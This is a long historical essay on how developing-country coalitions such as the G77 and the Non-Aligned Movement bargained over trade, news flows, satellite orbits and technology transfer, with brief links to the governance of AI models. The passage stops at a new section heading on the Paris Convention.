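# Developing-country coalitions in past technology regimes and in the governance of AI

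## Who the coalitions are and how they bargain

The Global South is a political grouping of the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, many of which lie north of the equator. Since the 1960s these countries have bargained together over the rules of the world economy, chiefly at the United Nations. From the 1970s they also tried to change the international rules on news flows, patents, technology transfer, medicines, genetic data and the internet. They won some of what they asked for, but several campaigns stalled.

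The same countries now take part in talks on artificial intelligence (AI), where their earlier experience bears on two questions. The first is whose values AI models express. A company that trains a model chooses the training material and writes the model's instructions, and these choices determine how the model tends to answer questions about religion, politics or family life. People in countries that had no say in those choices then use the model. The second question is who may inspect or restrain the companies that build the most capable models. Governments can make rules for firms on their own territory, but most developing countries host no such firm.

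### From decolonisation to the Group of 77

The older of the two main coalitions is the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members, mostly former colonies, joined neither side in the Cold War. Asian and African governments took up that position at a conference in Bandung, Indonesia, in 1955, and the movement held its first summit in Belgrade in 1961. Decolonisation meanwhile raised the United Nations' membership from 60 states in the mid-1950s to 99 by 1960, and the United States could no longer count on a majority in the General Assembly, where every state has one vote. The next step, according to John Toye's *UNCTAD at 50* (2014), was a meeting in Cairo in July 1962, where 36 developing countries, including a few from Latin America, called for a UN conference on trade.

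They complained that the existing institutions served other countries' needs. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 pact among 23 countries, focused on lowering tariffs on industrial goods, which did little for countries that had hardly any industry yet. When several Asian countries built up their textile exports, Canada, Britain and the United States threatened to use GATT rules against them until they agreed to limit their sales.

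Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist, developed a theory that supported the grievance. In a boom, he argued, the prices of raw materials rise faster than those of manufactured goods, but in a slump they fall so much further that exporters of raw materials end up worse off. He attributed this to unionised workers in the industrial countries, whose ability to resist wage cuts held up the price of what they made. Over repeated cycles, the gains from technical progress therefore accumulated in the industrial countries. Prebisch concluded that free trade suited countries with similar economic structures, and that poor countries needed different treatment.

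He ran the conference that followed, the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which met in Geneva from March to June 1964 with 120 countries present. The conference changed little in trade policy, but on 15 June seventy-seven developing countries issued a joint declaration that founded the Group of 77 (G77), and in December the General Assembly made UNCTAD a permanent body. The G77 has kept its name for historical reasons, although it now has 134 members. *60 years of Contribution of the Group of 77 and China* (Li and Danish, 2024) reports that developing countries account for 86.4 per cent of the world's population and 58 per cent of world output.

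The two coalitions overlap, and they have divided the work between them. According to a United Nations (2014) history published for the G77's fiftieth anniversary, the Non-Aligned Movement made economic development a matter for presidents and prime ministers in the early 1970s, while the G77 negotiated the details in UN bodies.

### How the bloc negotiates

In Geneva the developing countries began by voting together on every resolution. This startled the richer delegations but achieved little because, as Toye observes, it was futile to keep outvoting countries that still would not grant the concession. Richard Gardner, who spoke for the developed countries, objected that six countries carried on 70 per cent of world trade and would not submit to a majority of states with equal votes. The compromise was that developing, industrial and Soviet-bloc states would first settle positions within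 their own groups and then negotiate with the other groups.

That is still roughly how the G77 works. A chair speaks for all the members, and the office passes each year to another region; Uruguay holds it in New York for 2026. Decisions require consensus. Baumann, Novoselova and colleagues (2024), in *The Group of 77 and Global Dialogue*, found almost no fixed procedure for reaching it. Two of them added in The Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024) that a government which wants to influence a decision must have someone in the room, since the group has no system for written contributions. Many members keep only a handful of diplomats in New York. In practice, some 10 to 30 states do the deciding. Smaller members put up with this because support is reciprocal: the others may kill one of their proposals and back the next. (Only 10 of the 36 interviews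 behind this account were with G77 delegates, against 16 with delegates from rich countries, so it leans somewhat on the view from outside.)

The method is slow. When a UN working group met on 3 March 2026 to hear comments on a revised draft resolution, Uruguay's ambassador could give only preliminary comments on behalf of the Group of 77 (2026) because its members were still consulting one another.

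Once the G77 has a position, most members keep to it. Baumann and colleagues examined General Assembly votes since 2015 and counted every "no" or abstention by a G77 member on an adopted resolution as a defection. The average defection rate was about 10 per cent, and about 3 per cent on resolutions the group itself had sponsored. These figures slightly overstate the group's unity because they cover only matters that reached a vote. On gender, for example, members have been unable to agree on a position in the Assembly.

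Sources disagree on whether China belongs to the Group of 77, which issues its statements as "the Group of 77 and China". In Xinhua's *China firmly stands with G77 in safeguarding int'l fairness, justice* (2024), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman calls China the group's "closest cooperation partner". The foreign minister, Wang, also spoke of "China and G77 members" as separate parties in *As a Member of the Developing World China Will Always Speak up* (2013). Baumann and colleagues, however, treat China as a member. They say it has gone in a decade from silent observer to something like the group's "big brother", and that smaller countries feel its influence acutely. The Chinese government describes the relationship as solidarity. In January 2026, another spokesman promised that China, as the largest developing country, "stands firmly with the G77" (Xinhua, 2026).

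### The New International Economic Order

The coalitions made their most ambitious demand in 1974. After war broke out in the Middle East late in 1973, OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, used its control of supply to raise the price of a barrel from $3.02 to $11.60, and other producers of raw materials hoped to do the same by acting together. On 1 May 1974, at a special session that grew out of a Non-Aligned summit, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* (1974) without a vote. The declaration argued that the world's economic system had been set up before most developing countries won their independence, and that it perpetuated inequality. By its figures, developing countries had 70 per cent of the world's people and 30 per cent of its income.

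Their proposed remedies included fairer prices for raw materials, trade preferences that poor countries need not return, and supervision of transnational companies. They also asked for technology transfer, in which those who hold a technology pass equipment, designs, rights and working know-how to those who do not. The declaration did not cover news and information, but within a few years developing countries extended the argument to them, reasoning that a country which depends on foreign agencies for its news is not fully independent either.

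The United States and many other industrial countries recorded strong disapproval of parts of the accompanying programme of action but did not block the declaration. In December the Assembly adopted a companion Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to 6. In the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), the foreign ministers say that the imbalances in trade, finance and technology that led to the group's creation "persist to this day".

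### Why a majority is not control

With 134 of the UN's 193 members, the G77 can pass almost any General Assembly resolution it agrees on, including those on budgetary and other important questions, which need a two-thirds majority. But outside the UN's own budget and internal affairs, the Assembly can mostly only make recommendations, and a state that ignores one does not break international law merely by doing so. G77 diplomats understand this, according to Baumann and colleagues, and rich countries can discourage a vote by threatening to disregard the result. Partly for that reason, the Assembly adopts most of its resolutions, some 320 a year, without a vote.

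Treaties bind only the states that join them. A state normally signs first and then ratifies, often with its legislature's approval, and a treaty can lose much of its support between the two steps. At a conference in Havana that ended in March 1948, 53 of the 56 countries present signed a charter for an International Trade Organization. Developing countries had won concessions in it, including a limited right to protect new industries. The US administration stopped seeking Congress's approval in 1950 because of domestic opposition, and in the end only Liberia ratified the charter. The GATT, intended as a stopgap, lasted until 1994.

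Money also limits what the coalitions can achieve. Rich countries dominate the funding of the UN, and votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank depend on economic weight, which gave the United States a veto. UNCTAD's officials had the same problem with the Common Fund for Commodities, their flagship project for the new economic order. In 1974 they proposed raising $6 billion for stocks of cocoa, copper, rubber and other goods, which a new agency would manage to steady prices. The oil exporters, who had the cash, declined to be major investors, and only 18 developing countries pledged contributions at the UNCTAD conference of 1976. The industrial countries that were prepared to pay for the fund could therefore, in Toye's words, "dictate its ultimate design", and a much reduced version took effect in 1988.

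A majority can still start a negotiation that rich countries oppose. In 2023 Nigeria, on behalf of the African states, asked the General Assembly to start work on a binding convention on international tax. Rich countries wanted to keep the subject at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich economies, and they lost by 125 votes to 48. The vote created a new negotiation, although Baumann and colleagues consider such victories "typically" pyrrhic. By August 2024, Li and Danish report, governments had adopted the negotiation's terms of reference. Any resulting convention will bind only the states that ratify it.

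The tax vote was also an example of forum shifting, which means moving a negotiation to a body whose rules or membership favour the mover. Industrial countries had used the choice of forum to their advantage in 1964, when they insisted that tariff cuts on developing countries' manufactures stay with the GATT.

Holdout leverage is bargaining power from being able to withhold something the other side needs. In the early 1970s the G77, voting together, could block any amendment to the IMF's founding articles, and it wanted new development finance in return for its consent. It lost this leverage when the industrial countries found that they did not need the reform.

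Benefit-sharing obliges those who use a resource to give money, products or knowledge to those who supplied it. Under such a rule, a country that sent a flu virus sample abroad might receive some of the vaccine a company made from it.

### Whom the coalitions speak for

"Global South" covers governments with opposed interests. The oil price rise that encouraged the demands of 1974 badly hurt the members that imported oil. During the campaign for the Common Fund, Latin American coffee producers held out for a version that left their control over coffee intact, and Saudi Arabia was wary of upsetting the industrial countries in which it wanted to invest its oil money. The STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD-III, Santiago* recounts an ideological division at UNCTAD's 1972 conference, where one camp sought more trade and aid while another blamed imperialism for the gap between rich and poor. Costa Rica, El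 Salvador, Peru and the United Arab Emirates abstained even on the tax resolution, a high point of unity. Li and Danish, who write as supporters of the group, concede that "differences of national interests abound". In AI the differences are at least as wide, because Chinese companies train their own advanced models while most other developing countries rely on models from abroad.

Governments also do not necessarily speak for their populations. Baumann and Novoselova point out in The Global Observatory that some G77 members are authoritarian or kleptocratic. They note that Nigeria, in the tax debate, rejected "narratives of local governance and corruption" as an explanation for African countries' problems, and they object that this complaint is awkward coming from a country that ranks among the most corrupt. The complaint about tax rules may still have been fair, since a government can represent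 its people poorly and be right that a rule is unjust. The problem is harder to get around when the dispute is over the values in AI models. A ministry that asks for models to respect its national culture may be passing on what its citizens want, or it may want a model that avoids criticising the government, and nobody can tell which from a UN vote.

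## The campaign for a new world information order

In the 1970s a newspaper in Lagos, Lima or Manila that wanted foreign news usually got it from four news agencies: Associated Press (AP) and United Press International (UPI) in the United States, Reuters in Britain and Agence France-Presse (AFP) in France. The same four reported on Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines for the rest of the world. Developing countries spent about fifteen years trying to change this, mainly at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, where each member state has one vote. They called their goal a New World Information and Communication Order (NWICO).

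### From Algiers to Colombo

At the Non-Aligned Movement's 1973 summit in Algiers, 75 countries declared that imperialism extended to "the cultural and social fields" and called for joint action on mass communication. The detailed programme followed in 1976. A symposium in Tunis in March demanded the "decolonisation of information", and in July the movement's information ministers met in New Delhi. In their declaration, reproduced in Nordenstreng's *The New World Information and Communication Order*, the ministers complained that a few agencies in a few rich countries decided what the world should know, so that other peoples had to see each other, "and even themselves, through the medium of these agencies". They argued that freedom of information in such conditions meant the freedom of a few to spread what they liked. A month later, the movement's summit in Colombo declared that a new order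 in information was "as vital as a new international economic order".

The campaign challenged the "free flow of information", a principle the UN had accepted in 1946. Carlsson, in *From NWICO to global governance of the information society*, traces the idea to the United States near the end of the Second World War, where it appealed to people tired of wartime censorship and suited American businesses looking for markets. The campaigners replied that a right to publish is of little use to a country without transmitters, trained reporters or a news agency. Carlsson sums up their demands as four Ds: democratising the flow of news between countries, decolonising it, demonopolising it (limiting the power of transnational media companies), and developing national media.

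The New Delhi meeting also founded a Press Agencies Pool, through which the members' national news agencies would exchange stories directly. Many of those agencies belonged to governments, so even if the pool reduced dependence on Western companies, it could still leave readers with official news.

### What the studies of news flows found

Researchers could check some of the facts behind the complaint. Hamid Mowlana, a professor in Washington, reviewed their work in UNESCO's *International Flow of Information* (1985). By his figures, the four Western agencies sent out 32.85 million words a day, including 17 million from AP and 11 million from UPI. Five smaller agencies, those of West Germany, Italy, Spain and Yugoslavia and the cooperative Inter Press Service, sent 1.09 million in total. This thirty-to-one ratio covers what the agencies transmitted, which was far more than any editor could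 print. Other studies looked at what newspapers and broadcasters used.

| Media studied | What came from the large Western agencies |
|---|---|
| Four Norwegian newspapers, coverage of three crises, 1960s | 87 per cent of items |
| Leading papers in India, Kenya, Lebanon, Japan and Norway, 1961 and 1968 | At least half of international items |
| Fourteen Asian newspapers, 1977 | More than three-quarters of Third World news from outside the paper's own country |
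| Nigerian broadcasters, 1977 | 85 per cent of foreign stories, counting film from Visnews, a television agency in which Reuters had a part |
| Canadian newspapers, 1978 | Over 70 per cent of news about the United States |
| Sixteen dailies in 14 Latin American countries, 1970s | 80 per cent of foreign news |

Norwegian and Canadian newspapers relied on the news agencies about as heavily as Latin American ones did, as was normal for any newspaper that could not afford its own correspondents. The poorer countries had the further problem that their own media were too weak to report even domestic events fully, let alone sell that reporting abroad.

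The International Association for Mass Communication Research carried out the largest study of the period, covering 29 countries, at UNESCO's request. UNESCO published the results in *Foreign News in the Media* (1985). Thirteen research teams monitored newspapers and broadcasts, in most cases for a single week in 1979. They counted foreign news items with a common coding scheme and added a qualitative reading to pick up what the counts missed. Political news dominated almost everywhere. Media in every part of the world also gave most attention to their own region, a pattern that Schulz (2001), in *Foreign News in Leading Newspapers of Western and Post-Communist Countries*, calls "universal regionalism". He concludes that the study justified several, but not all, of the campaigners' arguments.

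The regional pattern is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the complaint. If the agencies had imposed a Western view of what mattered, newspapers in Africa and Asia should have resembled those in London and New York more than they did. But the study was better at counting stories than at judging how they portrayed a country, and a single week may be unusual. The researchers also disagreed about what they had found. They included Kaarle Nordenstreng, a Finnish professor who supported the new order, and Robert Stevenson, an American who doubted much of the case for it. The *Background Notes* to a follow-up study refer readers to their "differing interpretations of the data".

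Stevenson also edited, with Donald Shaw, *Foreign News and the New World Information Order* (1984), an analysis of media in 17 developing countries and of the four agencies' output. The US Information Agency, a government body, paid for it. Stevenson and his colleague Richard Cole found that, outside a paper's own region, Western Europe and North America received the widest coverage, while Eastern Europe and the developing regions received the least. This supported the developing countries' complaint. They also found that bad news predominated in the developing countries' own media, which did not support it. A 1982 study of African newspapers by a different researcher, Ume-Nwagbo, reached the same result as this second finding, which makes the US funding less of a reason to discount it.

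Some of the distortion arose after the news had left the agencies. Cleveland Wilhoit and David Weaver compared the foreign news sent by two American wire services with what eleven small Indiana dailies printed. The wires carried a fairly varied mix, including some reports on development. The newspapers printed much less of it, and their selection was heavier in violence and conflict. Wilbur Schramm and Erwin Atwood, who compared agency copy with 19 Asian dailies in December 1977, concluded that the agencies alone could not explain what readers got, since much depended on each country's national agency. The studies support the claim that news was unbalanced in volume and direction. They give much less support to the idea that four companies determined what everyone else printed, and an international rule aimed only at those companies would not have changed editors' choices.

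### The Mass Media Declaration and the MacBride Commission

Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had begun a separate project at UNESCO, a declaration on how the mass media should serve peace. By the time UNESCO's General Conference met in Nairobi in late 1976, the draft contained two provisions that Western governments and publishers would not accept. One referred to the UN resolution that equated Zionism with racism. The other made states responsible for the international activities of all media under their jurisdiction, which would have given governments a reason to control those media.

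The United States threatened to leave UNESCO. UNESCO's Director-General, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, avoided a vote by postponing the declaration and appointing a commission to study communication problems. Western diplomats offered equipment and training. At the next conference, in Paris in 1978, the American ambassador John Reinhardt contrasted "restrictive declarations" with "positive cooperation" and promised help for journalism schools and rural satellite services. Delegates called the proposed aid a Marshall Plan of telecommunications, after the American aid that rebuilt Western Europe.

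The conference still adopted the declaration by consensus that November, but the offer helped Western delegates soften the text. In *MacBride Report as a Culmination of NWICO*, Nordenstreng (2010) describes how he worked out the compromise behind the scenes with a British journalist and a Peruvian journalist-diplomat. His accounts of the campaign are the fullest, but he was a participant in it. The final Mass Media Declaration dropped the article on state responsibility. It was not binding, and it set out what journalism could contribute to peace, human rights and the struggle against racism and apartheid.

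Seán MacBride, who chaired the new commission, had been chief of staff of the Irish Republican Army in his youth and later helped to found Amnesty International. He had won the Nobel and Lenin peace prizes. His fifteen colleagues included the Colombian novelist Gabriel García Márquez, the American journalist Elie Abel and Sergei Losev, who ran the Soviet news agency TASS. Their report, *Many Voices, One World*, came out in 1980 with 82 recommendations. The members agreed that the imbalance was unacceptable but could not agree on how to define the new order.

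Much of the advice in UNESCO's *The MacBride Report 1980* (1980) was practical, such as building national news agencies, putting rural radio ahead of television, cutting telecommunication and postal charges for news, and looking for ways to make newsprint from plants such as kenaf. García Márquez and Juan Somavía of Chile added a warning that money and training would not be enough, and that a Marshall Plan would tend to reproduce Western values in the countries it helped.

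When the General Conference met in Belgrade that autumn, M'Bow kept the 82 recommendations off the agenda. Carlsson sees this as a change of position, because M'Bow had backed the developing countries and was now trying to mediate. Delegates agreed instead on a resolution listing eleven considerations on which a new order "could be based". They included the removal of harmful monopolies "public or private", freedom of the press, respect for cultural identity, and a freedom for journalists "inseparable from responsibility". The list offered something to every side. A Soviet official hailed a victory over imperialism, while an American official reported progress in turning UNESCO away from Soviet ideas.

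The most concrete result was the International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC), which channelled aid to media in poorer countries. An American account on the Nautilus Institute's website (2012) credits the United States with proposing it. Developing countries had wanted a special fund at UNESCO, and the compromise was closer to the American plan. The IPDC never raised enough money to meet the need, but Nordenstreng remarks that Western governments would hardly have offered even this much without pressure from the wider campaign.

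### Would the new order have meant censorship?

Western news organisations feared that calls for balance would lead to governments deciding who could work as a journalist and what they could write. Rosemary Righter, a British journalist and one of the campaign's best-known critics, predicted after Belgrade that governments would mobilise the media for national unity and political goals. The worry had some foundation. In February 1981 a paper prepared for a UNESCO meeting proposed an international commission to protect journalists on dangerous assignments. The commission would issue identity cards and could withdraw them, which would let it decide who counted as a journalist.

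The MacBride commission called for the abolition of censorship and arbitrary control of information, and said that any restriction should be based on law and subject to court review. It asked countries to admit foreign correspondents and let them talk to unofficial as well as official sources. It said that codes of ethics should come from the profession, without government interference. It also declined to recommend special protection for journalists, because deciding who qualified would amount to licensing. MacBride himself disagreed and wanted a protected status. Losev objected to the passage on censorship, which he considered a matter for each country's law.

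A government that wanted to control the media could still have used parts of the report to justify doing so. The commission wanted every country to adopt a communication policy linked to its "overall social, cultural, economic and political goals". It recommended cultural policies that would "involve the media", guidelines for the content of advertising, and a preference for non-commercial media as systems expanded. Abel protested that the commission had never seen evidence that commercial influence necessarily harmed the flow of news, and pointed out that investigative journalism depends on media that can survive without politicians' favours. His point was especially strong for countries where the state was the only likely source of non-commercial money. A ministry that writes guidelines in the name of national culture, whether for advertisements then or for AI models now, may be doing so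 to protect itself.

So the charge of censorship is wrong about the report, though it fits some of the campaign's supporters better. Nordenstreng goes further and calls the Western campaign against the new order a "Big Lie", arguing that no Third World dictator used the new order as an excuse to suppress the media. But many of these dictatorships already controlled their media and needed no excuse from UNESCO. Critics could reasonably fear what a majority of such governments might write next. In Belgrade, Venezuela had proposed studies towards a formal declaration on the new order, and a committee approved the idea by 51 votes to 6, with 26 abstentions.

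### The American and British withdrawals

In May 1981, 63 delegates from 21 countries met at Talloires in France and urged UNESCO to stop trying to regulate the world's news. Most of them were owners, managers or senior journalists of private media. The US House of Representatives then passed a resolution to withhold the American contribution, about a quarter of UNESCO's budget, if the organisation licensed journalists, censored news or imposed mandatory codes of ethics. President Ronald Reagan wrote to the Speaker in support.

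The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, and Britain left a year later. UNESCO had done none of the things named in the House resolution, and Nordenstreng concludes that the real motive was a refusal to be outvoted in any UN body. Carlsson notes that the American government cited NWICO as one reason, alongside inefficiency and "politicised" management. The two explanations are compatible, because a government that wanted to make an example of some UN agency had good reason to pick the one that American newspapers already disliked.

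UNESCO lost a large part of its income, and the developing countries lost influence inside it. They still had a majority in the UN General Assembly, which passed its yearly resolution on information in December 1985 by 121 to 19, with 8 abstentions, but the resolution made no practical difference. Federico Mayor of Spain replaced M'Bow in 1987 and moved UNESCO back towards the free-flow position, and the General Conference of 1989 took the new order off the agenda. Some of the new order's themes returned under other names at the World Summit on the Information Society in 2003.

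Britain rejoined UNESCO in 1997 and the United States in 2003. The United States stopped paying its dues in 2011, after UNESCO admitted Palestine. It left at the end of 2018 and came back in July 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration gave notice that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026, citing Palestine's membership among its reasons. As of early December 2026, the United States is still a member.

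### Two disputes over satellites

While UNESCO debated news agencies, governments elsewhere in the UN system were debating satellites, including those that would broadcast television directly to home dishes. Foreign programmes ordinarily reached viewers through local stations, which governments could regulate, but direct broadcasting would bypass those stations. The Soviet Union and many developing countries therefore wanted broadcasters to obtain the receiving country's consent. The United States regarded this as a veto on free speech.

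On 10 December 1982 the General Assembly adopted principles on international television broadcasting by satellite by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan were among those that voted against. Under the principles, a state planning such a service should notify the countries it meant to reach, consult any that asked, and begin only on the basis of agreements with them. But the resolution was a recommendation, and several of the countries best able to launch these services had opposed it. STAR TV began broadcasting from Hong Kong across much of Asia in 1991. Governments that objected to foreign channels turned to measures they could enforce at home, as China did when it restricted private satellite dishes in 1993.

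The second dispute was over orbital positions for satellites. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth in one day and so appears to stand still, which makes it useful for communications. If two such satellites are too close together and use the same frequencies, their signals interfere. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, protected whoever registered a position first. Developing countries expected the good positions to be gone by the time they could afford a satellite. The MacBride Commission supported them, describing the orbit and the radio spectrum as finite resources that countries should share more equitably.

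Developing countries won reserved orbital positions for satellites, which are still in the ITU's Radio Regulations. In 1977 ITU members agreed on a plan that gave countries in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific their own orbital positions and channels for satellite television, and a plan for the Americas followed in 1983. A 1988 conference extended the approach to general satellite communications, reserving at least one position, with frequencies, for every member country, whether or not it had a satellite.

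The difference is partly that the regulations are a treaty, but more that rich countries had a reason to stay in it. A company that launches a satellite needs other countries to keep off its frequencies, and only a system that nearly everyone accepts can ensure that. Developing countries could therefore ask for something in return for accepting the rules. They had no such leverage over direct broadcasting, because a broadcaster needed only viewers, and the receiving government could not easily stop them from watching. Prior consent would also have given governments a say over programmes, whereas reserving an orbital position for one country did not restrict what others broadcast from theirs. Western publishers and broadcasters, so active at UNESCO, therefore had less reason to fight over orbital positions.

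The concession also required industrial countries to give up fairly little. The 1988 plan covered frequency bands that they had hardly begun to use, and left the busiest bands to those who registered first. A reserved position is of little use to a country that cannot pay for a satellite, and interference from later networks has degraded some of the reservations. In 2019 an ITU conference set up a special procedure to help the affected countries get usable replacements. The plans do not cover the large fleets of satellites now in low orbits.

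### Why the campaign failed

The campaign was in retreat before the American exit, so the exit does not fully explain its failure. By 1980 M'Bow had shelved the commission's recommendations, the order had no agreed definition, and the debate was moving towards aid. The threat of an American exit had contributed to this retreat since 1976, and the later loss of money made a recovery very unlikely. Carlsson adds that developing countries could not easily campaign against the Western powers while asking them for more assistance. OPEC's weakening hold on the oil market had also reduced the bargaining power that had made the demands of the 1970s possible.

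Soviet support brought the campaign votes but also did it considerable damage. In 1972 it helped pass a UNESCO declaration on satellite broadcasting by 55 votes to 7, with 22 abstentions, over American opposition. But it also tied a complaint about dependence to a state that censored its own press, which made the censorship charge easy to believe. The CIA's *Reshaping the News* (1985) reported that Guyana's information minister had told the state-owned newspaper to use TASS items in every edition. The CIA had an obvious interest in finding such cases, but this one shows how a country could diversify its news sources by ministerial order without making its readers any freer.

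Schoemaker (2026), in *Past Debates Over Satellite Broadcasting Hold Lessons for Dialogues on AI*, argues that the campaigners were right in their concerns but chose the wrong method of governance. He writes that by taking everything to one intergovernmental body, they gave their opponents a single institution to discredit and abandon. This is a fair description of what happened at UNESCO, but the ITU was also a single intergovernmental body, and the orbital plans survived there because leaving would have hurt the countries that left. The United States lost very little by leaving UNESCO, since AP and Reuters went on selling news to the same newspapers, which still needed it.

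That need would have shrunk if developing countries had built agencies that their own editors wanted to use, and no Western government could have prevented them from trying. The Pan-African News Agency, which African governments created for this purpose, shows how hard it was. Levi Obonyo, a Kenyan media scholar, describes its troubles in WACC's *Revisiting MacBride* (2021). Its founding statute required it to pass on member governments' stories unedited. Many arrived long after the events and read like public relations. Messages between African countries often had to travel through the former colonial capitals, which was slow and expensive. At one point only eight of the 49 members of the Organisation of African Unity had paid their subscriptions in full, and a 1985 survey found that the agency supplied 9 per cent of the agency copy in Nigerian media. When Africa No Filter examined how African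 media covered other African countries in 2021, news agencies accounted for 43 per cent of the stories, and only 19 per cent of those came from agencies based in Africa.

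## The failed code on technology transfer

In the 1960s, factories in developing countries often made medicines, tyres or televisions under licence. A licence lets the buyer use a foreign company's patents, brand names or unpublished know-how, normally for a royalty, which is a percentage of sales. Developing countries accepted that they had to pay for technology but objected to other terms that suppliers put in the contracts. From the mid-1970s they tried to restrict those terms through a code of conduct at UNCTAD, and to loosen patent rules through the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright. Both attempts failed, and in 1994 the same governments accepted a trade agreement that obliged them to strengthen patents.

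### What a licence cost the buyer

Some of the best evidence for the complaint came from the Andean Pact, a trade bloc then made up of Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru. Constantino Vaitsos, who coordinated its studies of technology policy, drew on 451 licensing contracts from the five countries. *Considerations on Technological Requirements in Developing Countries* (Vaitsos 1972) reported that two-thirds of the contracts in Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru obliged the licensee to buy ingredients, parts or machinery from the company that supplied the know-how. In Colombia's drug industry, practically all contracts did.

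A hypothetical example based on his Colombian figures illustrates this. Suppose a drug maker in Bogotá is owned by the foreign firm that licenses its technology, and needs ingredients that sell for $100,000 elsewhere. The 17 foreign-owned companies in the study paid on average 155 per cent more than the price in other markets, so the Bogotá company would pay $255,000, an overcharge of $155,000. The overcharge in the study was six times the companies' royalties and 24 times their declared profits. At those ratios, the Bogotá company would also pay about $26,000 in royalties and declare a profit of about $6,500. Only the royalties would appear in Colombia's accounts as a payment for technology. If the company had paid the outside price for ingredients, its taxable profit would have been about $161,500, or 25 times as much.

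The parent company lost nothing by this, because the overcharge it received as the seller made up for the profit it gave up as the owner. Colombia, however, lost tax revenue and foreign currency. An independent Colombian firm with a similar contract paid the overcharge itself, but the average overcharge for such firms was only 19 per cent, or $19,000 on the same ingredients.

Other clauses limited what the licensee could do with the technology, and Vaitsos remarked that enough of them left the licensee with no real decision except whether to sign. Of the 409 contracts with information on exports, 317 banned them. A firm in Bogotá under such a ban could not sell its tablets in Lima, even though the Andean governments were trying to expand trade with one another. A grant-back clause required the licensee to hand over any improvements it made to the technology. If the firm's chemists found a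 way to keep tablets stable in a humid climate, the supplier could take the method without paying for it, and under an exclusive grant-back the firm could not license it to anyone else. Some contracts also fixed prices, limited output or required the firm to hire managers chosen by the supplier.

He attributed the terms to bargaining power. Supplying an existing technology to one more user costs its owner almost nothing, apart from perhaps tens of thousands of dollars to adapt it, while developing an alternative might cost the buyer millions. The price could fall anywhere between those amounts. The buyer was also at a disadvantage because it could not fully judge the know-how before acquiring it.

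A company that charged every user only the cost of one more copy would never recover its research spending. The lower price elsewhere might also come from a copier in a country without drug patents, such as Italy at the time. But these points justify an open royalty, which a government can tax and compare with other offers, better than they justify a charge hidden in an invoice. The drug figures were also extreme compared with average overpricing of about 40 per cent in Colombia's rubber industry and 25 per cent in chemicals. The drug sample covered only a quarter of the imports of firms that made up some 40 per cent of the industry.

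### The draft code and its three disputes

The General Assembly called for a code in 1974, as part of the programme for a New International Economic Order. Government experts started work in 1976, and a full UN conference held six sessions between 1978 and 1985. The Pugwash movement, an international network of scientists, wrote a draft to try to end an early impasse. The Western countries rejected it, according to Geoffrey Oldham, who recalled the talks for the STEPS Centre.

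The delegates nevertheless agreed on much of the text. Under UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1985), states could regulate licensing contracts, suppliers should disclose safety risks they knew of, and rich countries should help poorer ones with laboratories, training and cheap credit. Both sides also accepted a list of 14 practices that contracts should avoid, at least in some circumstances. The secretariat printed the disputed words in brackets and used asterisks to show who wanted them.

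One set of brackets, marking disputed text, concerned whether the code would be legally binding. The G77 wanted a treaty, "the only form capable of effectively regulating the transfer of technology". The Western countries offered "guidelines". The conference president suggested "universally acceptable recommendations", with a second conference five years later to reconsider their legal status. Even a binding code would have been hard to enforce, because the delegates had already agreed that the body overseeing it could not act as a tribunal or judge the conduct of any government or company.

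The second dispute was over restrictive practices, and sometimes over a single word. The draft discouraged grant-back clauses that were exclusive "or" unpaid. The G77 wanted the "or", because without it the code would discourage only clauses that were both. The Western countries also wanted the word "unreasonably" in several prohibitions, including the one on stopping a licensee from doing its own research.

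The wording reflected two different tests. Under Western competition law, the test is whether a restriction reduces rivalry in a market. The developing countries wanted to test whether it harmed the buyer's country, including its economic and technological development. The two tests often lead to the same result for independent firms, but they differ for a parent and its subsidiary, which do not compete with each other. A competition test would therefore treat most restrictions within a company as harmless. A development test would have covered them, and Vaitsos's Colombian figures suggest that most of the money was moving between parents and subsidiaries.

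The last dispute was over law and courts. According to UNCTAD's *Draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1988), a collection of expert papers, the developing countries at first wanted the buyer's country to supply both the law of the contract and the courts that would hear disputes. The Western countries wanted the parties to be free to choose both and to use arbitration. By 1985 the G77 had moved much closer to the Western position. Its last proposal let the parties choose the governing law if the buyer's country permitted it, but their choice could not displace the basic public policy of the countries involved. The president's text was close to this proposal, and the experts thought it reconciled the two sides.

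The parent–subsidiary question remained the main obstacle at the final session. Chakravarthi Raghavan, a Geneva journalist sympathetic to the developing countries, reported in *United Nations* (1985) that the negotiators worked through Thursday night and produced a compromise under which practices within a company would not count as "inappropriate" if they complied with the host country's laws and declared development policies. The Western side would not accept it, and G77 sources blamed the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. The talks broke off at four in the morning on Saturday 1 June 1985, and the conference closed on 5 June without a code.

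The Western governments had some reason to refuse. A company with factories in several countries has to decide which ones will export and where to do its research, and a "declared development policy" could be anything a minister had recently announced. But foreign subsidiaries already had to obey the law of the country they operated in, so host governments could already demand most of what the compromise required. It would have added the endorsement of the companies' home governments, which would then have found it harder to object when a host country enforced its rules.

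One participant told Raghavan that each country would now have to act on its own against transnational companies, and that the companies might come to want a code once they faced conflicting national laws. In 1987 five experts whom UNCTAD had invited to advise on the deadlock made a similar argument. They also advised the developing countries to accept a competition test, which would have excluded dealings between parent companies and their subsidiaries.

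A broader UN code on transnational companies also failed, and governments gave up on the talks in 1992. Sauvant (2015), who worked on the talks as a UN official, traces the idea in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations* to interference in Chilean politics by ITT, an American telephone company. President Salvador Allende denounced that interference at the General Assembly in 1972. Developing countries wanted to control such companies, while rich countries wanted rules on how host governments treated them.

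### The deadlock over the Paris Convention

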